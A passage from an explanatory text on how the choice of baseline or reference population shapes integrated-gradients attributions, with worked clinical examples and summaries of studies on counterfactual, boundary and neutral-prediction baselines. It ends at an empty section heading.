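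Using a separate reference for each subgroup makes subgroups harder to compare. Yan and colleagues compare attributions between younger and older patients to find interactions, where a feature's effect depends on age. If a feature's attributions differ significantly between the two groups, they recommend adding the interaction to a simpler statistical model.

Attributions can differ between groups in this way even when there is no interaction. Suppose a model is a weighted sum in which high blood pressure has a weight of 1, and 10 per cent of younger patients and 30 per cent of older patients have the condition. Measured against their own group's average, younger patients get an attribution of 0.9 if they have it and −0.1 if they don't. Older patients get 0.7 and −0.3. With enough patients, a statistical test would find that these attributions differ, although the model gives high blood pressure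 the same weight in both groups.

A change in an attribution's sign is better evidence of an interaction. In a weighted sum, the attribution for having a condition always has the same sign as the condition's weight, however common the condition is in the group. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, generally lowered the predicted risk of patients under 65 and raised it in older patients, so the forest probably treats it differently at different ages. Many of the other suggested interactions may also be useful, since adding all 221 to the statistical model raised its C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs it ranks in the right order, from 0.805 to 0.811.

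Yan and colleagues stress that their attributions are not causal, so none of this means that atrial fibrillation protects younger people from falling.

### Typical values for coded records

The main text of the BERT-LER paper describes a baseline of zeros, but an appendix makes exceptions for demographic details and laboratory results. Every record begins with codes for features such as age, sex and race. Because these positions always contain a code, a baseline of zeros there isn't neutral and could inflate the attributions to demographic features. The baseline for each demographic feature is therefore the average embedding of its possible codes, which for sex are male, female and unknown.

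Each code counts equally no matter how many patients have it, so "unknown" makes up a third of the baseline for sex even if it is rare. The model has 117 codes for age, and an age of 110 counts as much as an age of 50. This baseline is closer to representing a lack of information than to representing a typical person. One advantage is that the largest racial group doesn't dominate the baseline for race.

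BERT-LER sorts each laboratory result into one of ten bands by its rank among all results in a database of about 75 million patients, and the baseline uses the median band. The attribution is meant to show whether a high or low result affected the prediction. But the median comes only from people who had the test. Doctors seldom measure lactate in healthy people, so the median lactate in hospital records is likely to be higher than a healthy person's. A clinician who took "median" to mean "normal" would underestimate how unusual a result was.

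### The patient's own earlier state

The last row of the lactate table compares the patient with the same patient six hours earlier. This reference suits alerts, which notify staff when a risk score crosses a threshold. A nurse who receives an alert at noon may already know that the patient is old and has kidney disease, but wants to know why the alert came now. If the score was 2.1 at 6 a.m. and is 2.9 at noon, the attributions add up to 0.8 and show which changes account for the rise.

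A patient's earlier record has some advantages over an average. It describes a real person, so it can't contain an impossible combination of values, and it has the same sex and ancestry as the patient. The analyst also doesn't have to create an artificial healthy version of the patient.

However, the attributions then miss long-standing problems. A dangerously high creatinine gets an attribution of zero if it is the same as yesterday. In the table, the patient's lactate gets −0.30 because it has fallen from 4.2 to 3.2. This reflects the improvement but gives little indication of the remaining danger.

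The result also depends on how far back the analyst looks. A slow decline over a week may barely show in a comparison with the record from an hour ago. Missing tests are also a problem because software often fills a gap by repeating the last known value. The attribution is then zero whether the patient is stable or nobody has repeated the test.

### Whose average it is

When one group dominates the reference population, its typical values become the standard for everyone. Suppose that group A makes up a share p of the reference population and group B makes up the rest. If a feature averages m_A in the first group and m_B in the second, its overall mean is

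p × m_A + (1 − p) × m_B

In a weighted sum where the feature has weight w, a typical member of each group gets an attribution of

B: w × p × (m_B − m_A)

A: −w × (1 − p) × (m_B − m_A)

If group A makes up 90 per cent of the reference population, the attribution for a typical member of B is nine times as large as for a typical member of A and has the opposite sign, even though both people are ordinary for their own group.

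A reference average taken mostly from one sex can hide disease in the other. Creatinine comes from muscle, so men usually have more of it than women. Suppose the averages are 80 micromoles per litre for men and 60 for women, and a hospital's reference population is 90 per cent male. The reference average is then 78. A woman with a creatinine of 78 gets an attribution of zero for it, although her level is 30 per cent above the average for women and could be a sign of kidney disease.

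One site can dominate the average in the same way. The schizophrenia study combined 249 controls from four sites, with 121 from one site in the United States and only 18 from Singapore. For any brain connection, the overall average therefore lies 93 per cent of the way from Singapore's average to the average of the other controls. Some of the differences between sites may come from their scanners or how they recruited people. The study's main model includes layers meant to remove such differences, which should reduce the problem.

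The study also trained a separate model for each site. Each model's baseline is the average of the controls in its training data, which for Singapore would mean about 14 people at a time, too few for a precise average. One connection was important at all four sites, while others stood out at only one or two. These differences could come from the patients, the models or the baselines, because all three changed from site to site.

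Ancestry matters for the ageing clock. More than half of the people in the original hospital dataset came from Thailand, and about a third came from other Asian countries. When Meyer and colleagues applied the clock to a survey of people in the United States, its estimates were off by a median of only 0.66 years. But the gap between estimated and true age was largest for non-Hispanic Black people, and the researchers suggest that the make-up of the training data may partly explain this. They also note that typical creatinine levels differ between populations. If a clinic in the United States kept the Thai hospital's reference, some of that difference could appear in a patient's creatinine attribution and be mistaken for a fact about the patient's own kidneys.

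Matching the reference to the patient's sex or ancestry would remove these distortions, but it could also hide real disadvantages. If a group has high blood pressure because its members get poor medical care, a reference drawn from the same group makes high blood pressure look ordinary.

A matched reference can also hide unfairness in the model. Yan and colleagues suggest looking for bias by dividing patients by sex, ethnicity or deprivation and comparing the attributions, which might reveal that a model treats a disease differently in different groups. But if each group's own average is the baseline, everyone in a group matches the baseline on the feature that defines the group, so that feature gets an attribution of zero. If a model added a point to the risk of every patient from one ethnic group, these attributions would not show it.

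Small groups also make unreliable references. In the Scottish data, 84 per cent of patients were White and 0.4 per cent (891 people) were Black. About 3.5 per cent of the training patients were in the low-risk group. If the same share applied to Black patients, that group would include about 25 of them.

### Whether clinicians notice the reference

There is little direct evidence about whether clinicians notice the reference or understand how it affects the attributions. None of the six studies in this section reports testing how clinicians interpreted its attributions. They mostly check whether the important features agree with existing medical knowledge. For example, Yan and colleagues compared their recommendations with published research, and Withnell and colleagues compared their genes with a database of genes linked to each cancer.

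Agreement with medical knowledge is a useful check on the model, but it shows little about how the reader understands the explanation. It may not even distinguish between references. A raised lactate and a fast heart rate are both recognised signs of severe illness, so an explanation that ranks either one first would look reasonable to an expert. The expert could approve both explanations without noticing that they compare the patient with different references.

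Laboratory reports usually print a normal range, typically taken from healthy people, beside each result and mark values outside it as high or low. A clinician used to these reports could easily misread attributions that use an intensive-care average as the reference, mistaking a positive attribution for a "high" mark and a small one for a normal result.

A simple experiment could measure how often this happens. Researchers could show doctors the same patient with attributions based on either the intensive-care average or the healthy average, and name the reference for half of the doctors in each group. They could hide the raw measurements and ask whether the patient's lactate was normal. If doctors who saw the intensive-care version answered "yes" more often, even when the reference was named, a label alone would not be enough to prevent the misreading.

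## Baselines fitted to the patient or to the model's output

Even a well-matched reference population differs from the patient in ways that have nothing to do with illness. Skulls vary in shape, for example, so a comparison between two people's brain scans shows differences in skull shape as well as the tumour. An analyst can avoid this by making a separate baseline for each patient, such as a version of the same scan without the disease. Alternatively, the analyst can decide which model output counts as neutral and then look for inputs that produce it.

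### A healthy version of the same scan

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that in medicine, a baseline should represent the absence of disease. One of their examples is manometry, a swallowing test in which a catheter records pressure along the oesophagus. In some disorders the normal wave of pressure is weak or missing, so the abnormal part of the recording is close to zero. A baseline of zeros nearly matches that part, so integrated gradients gives it little attribution even though it shows the disease. A collapsed lung causes a similar problem on a chest X-ray, because the escaped air looks dark.

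Their solution is a counterfactual baseline, a generated version of the patient's own scan, changed just enough for the classifier to classify it as normal. They generate it with a second model, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a scan into a list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder turns a code back into a scan.

The software encodes the patient's scan and decodes it, which gives an image close to the original. It runs the classifier on this image and computes which small change to the code would most increase the probability of "normal". It makes that change, decodes the new code and runs the classifier again, repeating this process until the probability of "normal" reaches 0.99 or it has taken 50 steps. The last decoded image becomes the baseline, and integrated gradients runs as usual along the straight line from it to the real scan.

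To keep the baseline close to the patient, Geiger and colleagues rely on starting the search from the patient's own code and stopping as soon as the classifier is confident. The formula includes a penalty for distance, but they set its weight to zero. They can also sample 50 codes around the final one and average the results, which is expected gradients with 50 healthy versions of the same patient as baselines.

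Geiger and colleagues used the autoencoder in the November 2025 revision of the paper. A later version also tests a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it step by step while steering the image towards "normal". More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the patient's anatomy.

### Scores on three kinds of scan

Geiger and colleagues tested the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans with tumours. A mask marked the diseased area in each case. In the table, the first number in each cell is an overlap score, which is 1 if every pixel inside the mask ranks above every pixel outside it. The second is the share of the attribution that fell outside the mask.

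| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.19, 85% | 0.12, 92% | 0.39, 65% |
| All ones | 0.15, 88% | 0.15, 90% | 0.21, 84% |
| Expected gradients | 0.22, 83% | 0.12, 92% | 0.35, 75% |
| Average healthy scan | 0.21, 81% | 0.11, 91% | 0.18, 83% |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 0.32, 72% | 0.13, 88% | 0.45, 61% |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.23, 75% | 0.15, 85% | 0.44, 60% |

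The counterfactual baselines did best overall. Their advantage is clearest for manometry, where the order was the same under a different score in an earlier version of the paper (0.83 for the counterfactual, 0.79 for expected gradients and 0.75 for zeros). It is weakest for chest X-rays, where a baseline of ones (a white image) did best in the earlier version and still ties for the best overlap score.

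The average healthy scan is this experiment's closest equivalent to an average patient, and it did badly as a baseline for brain scans. With it, 83 per cent of the attribution fell outside the tumour, compared with 75 per cent for a single random healthy scan and 65 per cent for a black image. Black probably does well because most of these tumours look bright. Geiger and colleagues suggest that healthy scans do worse than counterfactuals because they can differ from the patient's scan in structure and brightness as well as in disease.

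Their explanation that zeros fail because they match missing signals has only partial support. If it is correct, a baseline of ones should do better than zeros wherever the disease is a missing signal. Ones did better on chest X-rays but not on manometry.

Most of the attribution still fell outside the mask with every baseline. Even in the best chest X-ray maps, 85 per cent of it was outside the collapsed lung. These scores measure agreement with the mask, which may not cover everything the classifier used.

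### What the baseline settles in advance

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the baseline is a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, every other pixel gets an attribution of zero, because x_i − b_i is zero there. One objection is that such a baseline confines the attributions to the lesion, whatever the classifier relied on.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Its score is 1 point for visible air plus 3 points for a drain, and a patient has both. If a generator makes the baseline by removing only the air, the drain appears in both images and gets no attribution. The map highlights only the air, so it looks correct even though the classifier mostly detects drains. Under completeness, the attributions add up to 1, although the patient's score is 4. This gap is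 a warning sign, but a doctor looking at a coloured map is unlikely to see the total.

Geiger and colleagues' definition of a perfect counterfactual excludes this case, because it requires the baseline to have a neutral prediction. The autoencoder search also offers some protection in practice, because it continues until the classifier is confident that the scan is normal. It would therefore have to remove the drain too, if the decoder can generate the same chest without one. The diffusion model offers less protection, because it is guided by the label "normal" and doesn't check the classifier's output. The software then moves weakly changed areas back towards the original scan, which reduces the attributions there by design.

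One reply to the objection is that the attributions depend on more than where the two images differ. Geiger and colleagues tested this by using only the difference between the scan and its counterfactual as the map. With the autoencoder, the share outside the mask rose from 61 to 89 per cent for brain scans and from 72 to 87 per cent for manometry, although the overlap score for manometry was slightly better, at 0.33. Generated images differ from the original in many small ways that don't affect the classifier, and the slopes filter these out. This is good evidence that integrated gradients adds something, but it doesn't help with the drain, because the attribution is zero wherever the two images are identical, whatever the slope.

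The attributions also depend on the generator. Two hospitals could use the same classifier on the same recording and get different maps because one uses an autoencoder and the other a diffusion model. To check how realistic the counterfactuals were, Geiger and colleagues measured the distance between groups of images, using features computed by the classifier. For brain scans, the distance from healthy images was 1,240 for diseased images and 291 for the autoencoder's counterfactuals. For chest X-rays, the distances were 414 and 388, so the counterfactuals were barely closer to the healthy images than the diseased images were. Two separate sets of healthy X-rays were only 21 apart.

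They acknowledge the problem with chest X-rays and describe counterfactuals as artificial constructs, more plausible than the usual baselines but not the truth. They also argue that better generators will give better attributions, and support this with a bound:

distance between IG(x; b) and IG(x; b\*) ≤ C × distance between b and b\*

Here IG(x; b) is the list of attributions with baseline b, b\* is the perfect counterfactual, and C depends on how steep the model is and how quickly its slopes change. A baseline closer to b\* therefore has a smaller maximum error, although its actual error could still be larger.

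An experiment by Geiger and colleagues supports the claim. They added tumour-shaped objects to healthy brain scans and trained a new classifier to detect them, so the unaltered scans were perfect counterfactuals. The scores gradually got worse as they moved the baseline from the unaltered scan, through the generated versions, to zeros.

Counterfactual baselines are least useful when the classifier misses a disease. If it already gives a diseased scan a 0.99 probability of being normal, the search stops immediately and the baseline is nearly the scan itself. The attributions then sum to nearly zero, and the doctor learns little about why the classifier failed.

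### Real cases from the opposite class

An analyst who doesn't trust a generator can take the baseline from real cases in the class that the model did not predict. Withnell and colleagues did this when they used normal breast tissue to explain cancer predictions.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to microscope slides of tissue. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the software cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patches from slides without one. Vu and colleagues rejected the usual alternatives because zeros may have an unintended meaning in these lists, the dataset mean is skewed towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

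They also changed what the attributions add up to. Their method integrates the slopes of the squared distance between the model's outputs along the path and its outputs for the baseline, so the total is the squared distance between the outputs for the slide and the baseline. If a model has one output, a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 both give a total of 4. A positive attribution therefore shows that a patch moves the model's output away from its output for the baseline, but not in which direction.

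The meaning of an opposite-class baseline depends on the classes. If a model distinguishes tumour from normal tissue, the attributions show what looks cancerous. If it distinguishes two types of lung cancer, the baseline is the other cancer, and signs of malignancy that both types share may get little attribution.

Particle physicists have a similar problem, because they look for rare events among many ordinary ones. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024), a network separates simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary collision, called the background. A baseline of zeros makes little physical sense, since an angle of zero is a particular direction. Bardhan and colleagues instead used about 200 background events as baselines, 20 of each kind, and averaged the resulting integrated gradients.

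To compare the baselines, they retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features. With fewer than about 15 features, the network was more accurate when the features were ranked with the background baseline than with zeros. This shows that the features ranked highest with the background baseline were informative, but they may not be the ones the original network relied on most.

Bardhan and colleagues also tried weighting each kind of background event by how often it occurs. The retrained networks did slightly better, and some particle masses that barely separate the two classes dropped in the ranking. A hospital explaining a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, would face the same choice. It could compare the patient with people who have other causes of chest pain, either in equal numbers for each cause or in the proportions found in its emergency department.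 In the second comparison, the most common cause has the most influence on the attributions.

For a rare disease, an opposite-class reference is almost the same as the average of the whole population. If 1 person in 100 has the disease, removing that person hardly changes the average. The choice matters more in a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease.

### Baselines on the decision boundary

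A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its prediction switches from one class to the other. Several researchers consider these inputs neutral because the model favours neither class.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines a neutral baseline as one whose predicted value equals the threshold the decision-maker acts on. If a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 5 per cent, a neutral baseline has a predicted risk of 5 per cent, and the attributions explain why a patient's risk is above or below that threshold.

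Several baselines can score exactly at the same threshold. Suppose a doctor acts when the invented risk score, 0.04 times age plus 0.02 times systolic pressure, exceeds 5.4. The patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150 scores 5.8, which leaves 0.4 points to explain. All four baselines in the table score exactly 5.4.

| Baseline (age, pressure) | How the analyst chose it | Attribution to age | Attribution to pressure |
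|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 130) | Change only the pressure | 0 | 0.40 |
| (60, 150) | Change only the age | 0.40 | 0 |
| (64, 142) | Same percentile for both | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| (62, 146) | Nearest point on the boundary | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Izzo and colleagues choose the baseline in the third row, where every feature is at the same percentile of its own distribution. The search starts with the lowest value of each feature and raises all the percentiles together until the output reaches the threshold. If a higher value of a feature lowers the risk, the search starts with that feature's highest value and moves down instead. If age and pressure follow bell curves with the same means (55 and 130) and standard deviations (15 and 20) as before, the search stops at about the 73rd percentile.

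This rule treats the features evenly and doesn't depend on their units, but it ignores correlations between them. If a score rises with weight and falls with height, a high threshold could require a baseline as heavy as the top 5 per cent of people and as short as the bottom 5 per cent. The search is simple only for a single-layer network. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues apply it backwards through the layers, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

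They tested the method on artificial data and on records of credit card clients, with a threshold of 50 per cent. Only their baseline made the model steadily less certain as they removed features, until its log-odds reached zero. The method partly guaranteed this result, because it constructs the baseline to have a probability of 50 per cent, which is equivalent to log-odds of zero. When they retrained the model without the top-ranked features, their baseline did best on the credit data, while averaging over real cases did best on the artificial data.

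### The nearest point on the boundary

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend a baseline that is on the classifier's decision boundary, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the explained input. A path from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times. Since a classifier's slopes are usually steepest at the boundary, the attributions then mix slopes from parts of it that have little to do with the patient.

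The search moves back and forth between the two classes. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability of 0.9 of having a disease. The software picks a random training case without the disease and moves the patient's values 40 per cent of the way towards it, because 0.9 is 0.4 away from 0.5. If the model gives the new values a probability of 0.3, the software picks a random case with the disease and moves them 20 per cent of the way towards it. The search ends when the probability is close enough to 0.5. The analyst repeats the search to collect many boundary points and uses the one nearest to the patient.

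Morasso and colleagues offer a proof that the search ends only at the boundary, because the step size is zero only there. The proof doesn't show that the search always reaches the boundary. They also shrink the steps over time to prevent endless loops, and this can make the search stall before it gets there.

The experiments used only simulated data with two or three features and simulated images made to resemble brain scans. The search found the same boundaries as two existing methods wherever those methods worked. This suggests that the search finds the right boundaries, but it doesn't show that the resulting attributions are useful to a doctor.

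For a weighted sum, choosing the nearest point has an odd consequence. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the attribution to feature i is

(f(x) − threshold) × w_i² / (sum of all squared weights)

Each feature's share of the total is therefore the same for every patient. A 40-year-old with a systolic pressure of 210 also scores 5.8 and gets the same 0.32 for age and 0.08 for pressure, despite being young and having dangerously high blood pressure. The shares also depend on the units. If the analyst standardises the features before measuring distance, both patients get 0.28 for age and 0.12 for pressure.

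When the model predicts the class being explained, the nearest baseline makes all the attributions positive. Morasso and colleagues consider this an advantage because mixed signs can be hard to interpret. But a clinician then can't see which findings count against the diagnosis. Morasso and colleagues recommend also looking separately at the differences from the baseline and at the accumulated slopes, which can still be positive or negative.

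### When 50 per cent is not neutral

Morasso and colleagues stop at a probability of 0.5, where a two-class model gives both classes equal probability. A clinician would rarely call a risk of 50 per cent neutral. Suppose a cancer affects 1 person in 100, doctors order a scan when the risk is above 5 per cent, and a model estimates a patient's risk at 10 per cent.

| Neutral risk | Total of the patient's attributions |
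|---|---|
| 50% (the model favours neither answer) | −40 percentage points |
| 5% (doctors order a scan) | +5 percentage points |
| 1% (overall rate of the cancer) | +9 percentage points |

This patient has ten times the usual risk and needs a scan, but with the 50 per cent baseline the attributions add up to a large negative number, which a doctor could take as reassurance. A model of a rare disease may also never give a real patient a risk as high as 50 per cent, so there may be no usable boundary.

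Izzo and colleagues' method avoids this problem if the analyst sets the threshold at 5 per cent. The attributions then explain a decision, which is often what a doctor has to justify. However, the threshold depends on the costs and harms of the scan as well as on the disease. If a safer scan became available and doctors lowered the threshold to 2 per cent, every patient's attributions would change even though the patients and the model stayed the same.

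### Averaging over people with a neutral prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, takes the neutral prediction to be the one a forecaster would make if they knew nothing about the case. This is the overall mean for a numerical outcome and the overall rate for a disease, which is 1 per cent in the table above.

Many different patients can have the neutral prediction, so Hentschel averages integrated gradients over real cases instead of choosing one. The method gives more weight to past cases whose predictions are closer to the neutral one, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the neutral prediction.

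Hentschel shows that the prediction for the average patient is not always neutral, as in the invented BMI model, so a mean baseline can give the wrong total. Expected gradients gives the right total if the model's average prediction matches the overall rate, but it can divide that total among the features differently from Hentschel's method.

Suppose a score gives 1 point for high blood pressure and 1 point for diabetes. Of four past patients, one has neither condition, two have only high blood pressure, and one has both. The average score is 1, so the neutral patients are the two with only high blood pressure. For a new patient with both conditions, expected gradients and the mean baseline both give 0.25 to blood pressure and 0.75 to diabetes. Hentschel's method gives 0 to blood pressure and 1 to diabetes, because both neutral patients have only high blood pressure.

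Hentschel says the expected gradients result gets the gap right but allocates it wrongly. The allocation is wrong only if the reader wants a comparison with neutral patients. A doctor might reasonably object to an explanation that gives no credit to high blood pressure, which accounts for half of this patient's score.

An advantage of the method is that every baseline is a real person. When an analyst has to show a single baseline, as in an audit, Hentschel suggests the input closest to the average patient among those with exactly the neutral prediction. The attributions still add up to the correct total, but this artificial patient may not resemble anyone in the data.

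There may also be few real people to average over. A very accurate model of a disease that affects 1 person in 100 might give most people a risk of 0.1 per cent and a few a risk of 90 per cent. The average is about 1 per cent, but nobody's prediction is close to that. The weighted average then has to include people whose predictions are far from neutral.

The overall rate is a sensible neutral value for a rare disease, but it depends on the reference population. Sepsis is much more common in intensive care than among all hospital patients, so the same patient could have a positive total when compared with all hospital patients and a negative total when compared with those in intensive care. Analysts sometimes train models on equal numbers of people with and without a disease. This makes the overall rate in the data 50 per cent, and the original problem returns unless the analyst corrects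 for it.

### A reference made of probabilities

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a set of predicted probabilities as the reference, rather than a chosen baseline input, and then finds an input that produces those probabilities. By default, the reference gives every class the same probability, which is 0.1 per cent for a model with 1,000 classes.

FRInGe plots a route from the model's probabilities for the explained image to the reference probabilities. The route is the shortest one under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and it forms an arc on a sphere whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. If a two-class model starts at 90 and 10 per cent, the halfway point to 50 and 50 is about 72 and 28, whereas simple averaging would give 70 and 30. FRInGe then changes the image in small steps so that the model's probabilities follow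 this route, and adds up the slopes along the way. The last image serves as the baseline.

Without further restrictions, the software can change the probabilities by adding speckles to the image. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore favour smooth changes and limit the size of each step. These limits can prevent the image from reaching the reference. The attributions still add up to the difference between the outputs for the first and last images, but the last image may not be neutral, so Martino and Tschiatschek report how far it is from the reference.

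The FRInGe paper compares its method with ten others on six image classifiers, using no medical images. One test measured how well the sizes of the attributions match the rise in the model's confidence as important pixels are restored. FRInGe had the best average score on five of the six classifiers. On Inception-v3, for example, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for ordinary integrated gradients. A method based on blurring did better when the test depended only on the order of the pixels, perhaps because the test also used blurring.

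Equal probabilities are a questionable choice for diagnosis because they depend on how the developer divided the classes. If a model sorts skin lesions into "melanoma" and "not melanoma", the neutral risk of melanoma is 50 per cent. If the developer splits "not melanoma" into nine conditions, the neutral risk falls to 10 per cent for the same patient.

Martino and Tschiatschek allow other references. A hospital could use the rate of each condition among its own patients, which would bring the method close to Hentschel's idea of neutrality. They also suggest a reference that gives two classes equal probabilities. For a breathless patient, the classes could be pneumonia and heart failure, and the attributions would show which parts of the X-ray led the model to rate one as more likely than the other.

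## How much attributions change in practice

Two hospitals that run the same model on the same patient can get different attributions for two reasons. They may use different kinds of baseline, such as zero and the average patient, so they are comparing the patient with different things. Or they may both compare the patient with a random sample of past patients but draw different samples. In that case they intend to make the same comparison, and any difference between their attributions is noise. Researchers have measured both kinds of change, though mostly in separate studies with different scores.

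### Comparing two rankings

Clinicians often see features listed in order of attribution, so many studies compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of the same n features. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d_i²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between feature i's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0, on average, for unrelated ones.

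The Jaccard index compares only the top-ranked features in each list. It is the number of features that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. The two lists of 50 cancer genes that shared 25 genes therefore have an index of 25/75, or 0.33, even though half of each list appears in the other.

A rank correlation can miss a change that a clinician would notice. Suppose a model has five features and two explanations differ only in the order of the first and second. The rank correlation is 0.9, and the Jaccard index for the top two features is 1 because both explanations include the same two. If the explanations instead differ only in the order of the second and third features, the rank correlation is still 0.9, but the Jaccard index falls to 0.33, and a clinician who sees only the top two features would see a new one.

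### One temperature, four baselines

The climate network of Mamalakis and colleagues is a clean example of the first kind of change, because the model and the explained input stay fixed while the baseline varies. The data come from 80 simulations of 1850 to 2100 by the same climate model. The network receives a 10,512-point temperature map from one simulation for one year and estimates that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do this well, it has to separate the warming that the simulations share from the natural variations of each one. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068°C.

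They then explained the estimate of 15.4°C for 2022 against the three baselines described earlier and a fourth, the map of 2025.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Total to explain | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, and part of Antarctica |
| Average map, 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
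| Map of 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average map, 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

The zero baseline highlights the tropics, which keep the planet far above 0°C but do little to distinguish one year from another. Using either 30-year average as the baseline highlights a different set of regions, which is nearly the same for both averages. Switching between the two averages mainly reverses the sign of those regions' contributions and changes their size.

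The attributions also differ from a simple map of temperature differences. The high latitudes warm strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022, but they contribute very little to the explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much between simulations to be a reliable guide to global warming. The 2025 map contains a strong pattern in the tropical Pacific from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural swing in ocean temperatures. This pattern barely appears in the attributions, as one would hope from a network that has learned to ignore natural variation.

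Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. In this case, the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. The researchers think the agreement comes from the simple network, which has 13 hidden units, and from a task that is close to linear. For a weighted sum, replacing baseline b with baseline c changes the attribution to feature i by

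w_i × (b_i − c_i)

whatever the explained input is. A more complicated model would probably give less orderly results, and this comparison covers one prediction, which the researchers judged by looking at the maps.

### Other comparisons between kinds of baseline

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of baselines on tabular data rather than images. Their five datasets covered human movement, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam email and the risk of reoffending. They combined four attribution methods with six kinds of baseline: a constant, the case farthest from the explained input, a blurred copy of the input, the input with random noise added, values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, and an average over a sample of training cases. For each combination, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random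 noise and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests that the model relies on those features.

No baseline was best everywhere. The farthest case and the evenly drawn values did worst, and often did little or no better than a random control. Haug and colleagues suggest that these baselines lie outside the range of realistic data or are outliers within it. The other four performed comparably.

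Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so a baseline of zero was already the average for those features. The constant baseline and the sample average were therefore nearly the same, and one would expect them to perform alike. This makes the result weaker evidence about how zero and the average compare than it seems.

In the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well. The features came from principal component analysis, which combines the original measurements into new ones, ordered from most to least variation captured. Haug and colleagues suggest that masking the first few removes most of the useful information, whichever baseline produced the ranking. They also warn that 99.8 per cent of the cases belong to one class, which their test does not account for.

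*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of baseline had a large effect on integrated gradients and a smaller one on two related methods. The paper explained the predictions of ResNet18, an image classifier, for 500 ImageNet photographs. Its score measures the classifier's confidence as pixels are added in order of attribution, minus its confidence as pixels are removed in that order. Higher scores are better.

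| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy of the photograph | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Guided integrated gradients replaces the straight path with one that changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first. Kim and colleagues introduce the spectral version, which adds the broad structure of the photograph before its fine detail. They conclude that their method is the least sensitive to the baseline, and the last column supports this for these three baselines.

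Each method has a different best baseline: the blurred copy for ordinary integrated gradients, the average colour for the guided version and black for the spectral one. The choice of baseline also affects which method appears to win. With a black baseline, the spectral method beats ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189, but with a blurred baseline its lead is only 0.010. With the average colour, the guided method comes first. Most of the methods in the paper's main comparison start from black, so part of the reported improvement over integrated gradients depends on that choice. (On the brain scans of Geiger and colleagues, a black baseline beat the average healthy scan, the reverse of the order for integrated gradients here.)

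These scores show that the baseline matters, but they don't measure how much the attributions changed. Two very different maps can get the same score, and a small change to a few decisive pixels can shift the score a lot. A higher score also may not mean that the baseline is more correct.

Not every study finds a large effect. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to recognise depression from two-second recordings of brain activity at 19 points on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, and the network classified about 91 per cent of them correctly. For integrated gradients, Šarčević and Frid compared a baseline of zeros with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. The ranking of the 19 channels stayed reasonably stable. They plot the agreement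 without giving the values, and their results section instead describes the second baseline as specific to each person, so it is not entirely clear which comparison the plot shows.

If the comparison was between zeros and noise, there are good reasons to expect stability. The researchers standardised each channel, so zero was its average value, and the noise varied around that same average. They also ignored the signs of the attributions and averaged their sizes over time, people and five versions of the network. This averaging can keep the group ranking stable even if the explanations for individual patients change considerably, and a doctor treating a patient needs the individual explanation.

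The same study found a larger disagreement between methods, which may partly come from baselines. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Deep SHAP's ranking had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with those of the other methods, while integrated gradients reached 0.93 with one of them. Šarčević and Frid attribute the gap to the methods' different assumptions. But Deep SHAP compared each recording with 40 random training examples and integrated gradients did not, so the comparison changed the baseline and the method together, which Mamalakis and colleagues warned against.

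### Drawing another sample of the same kind

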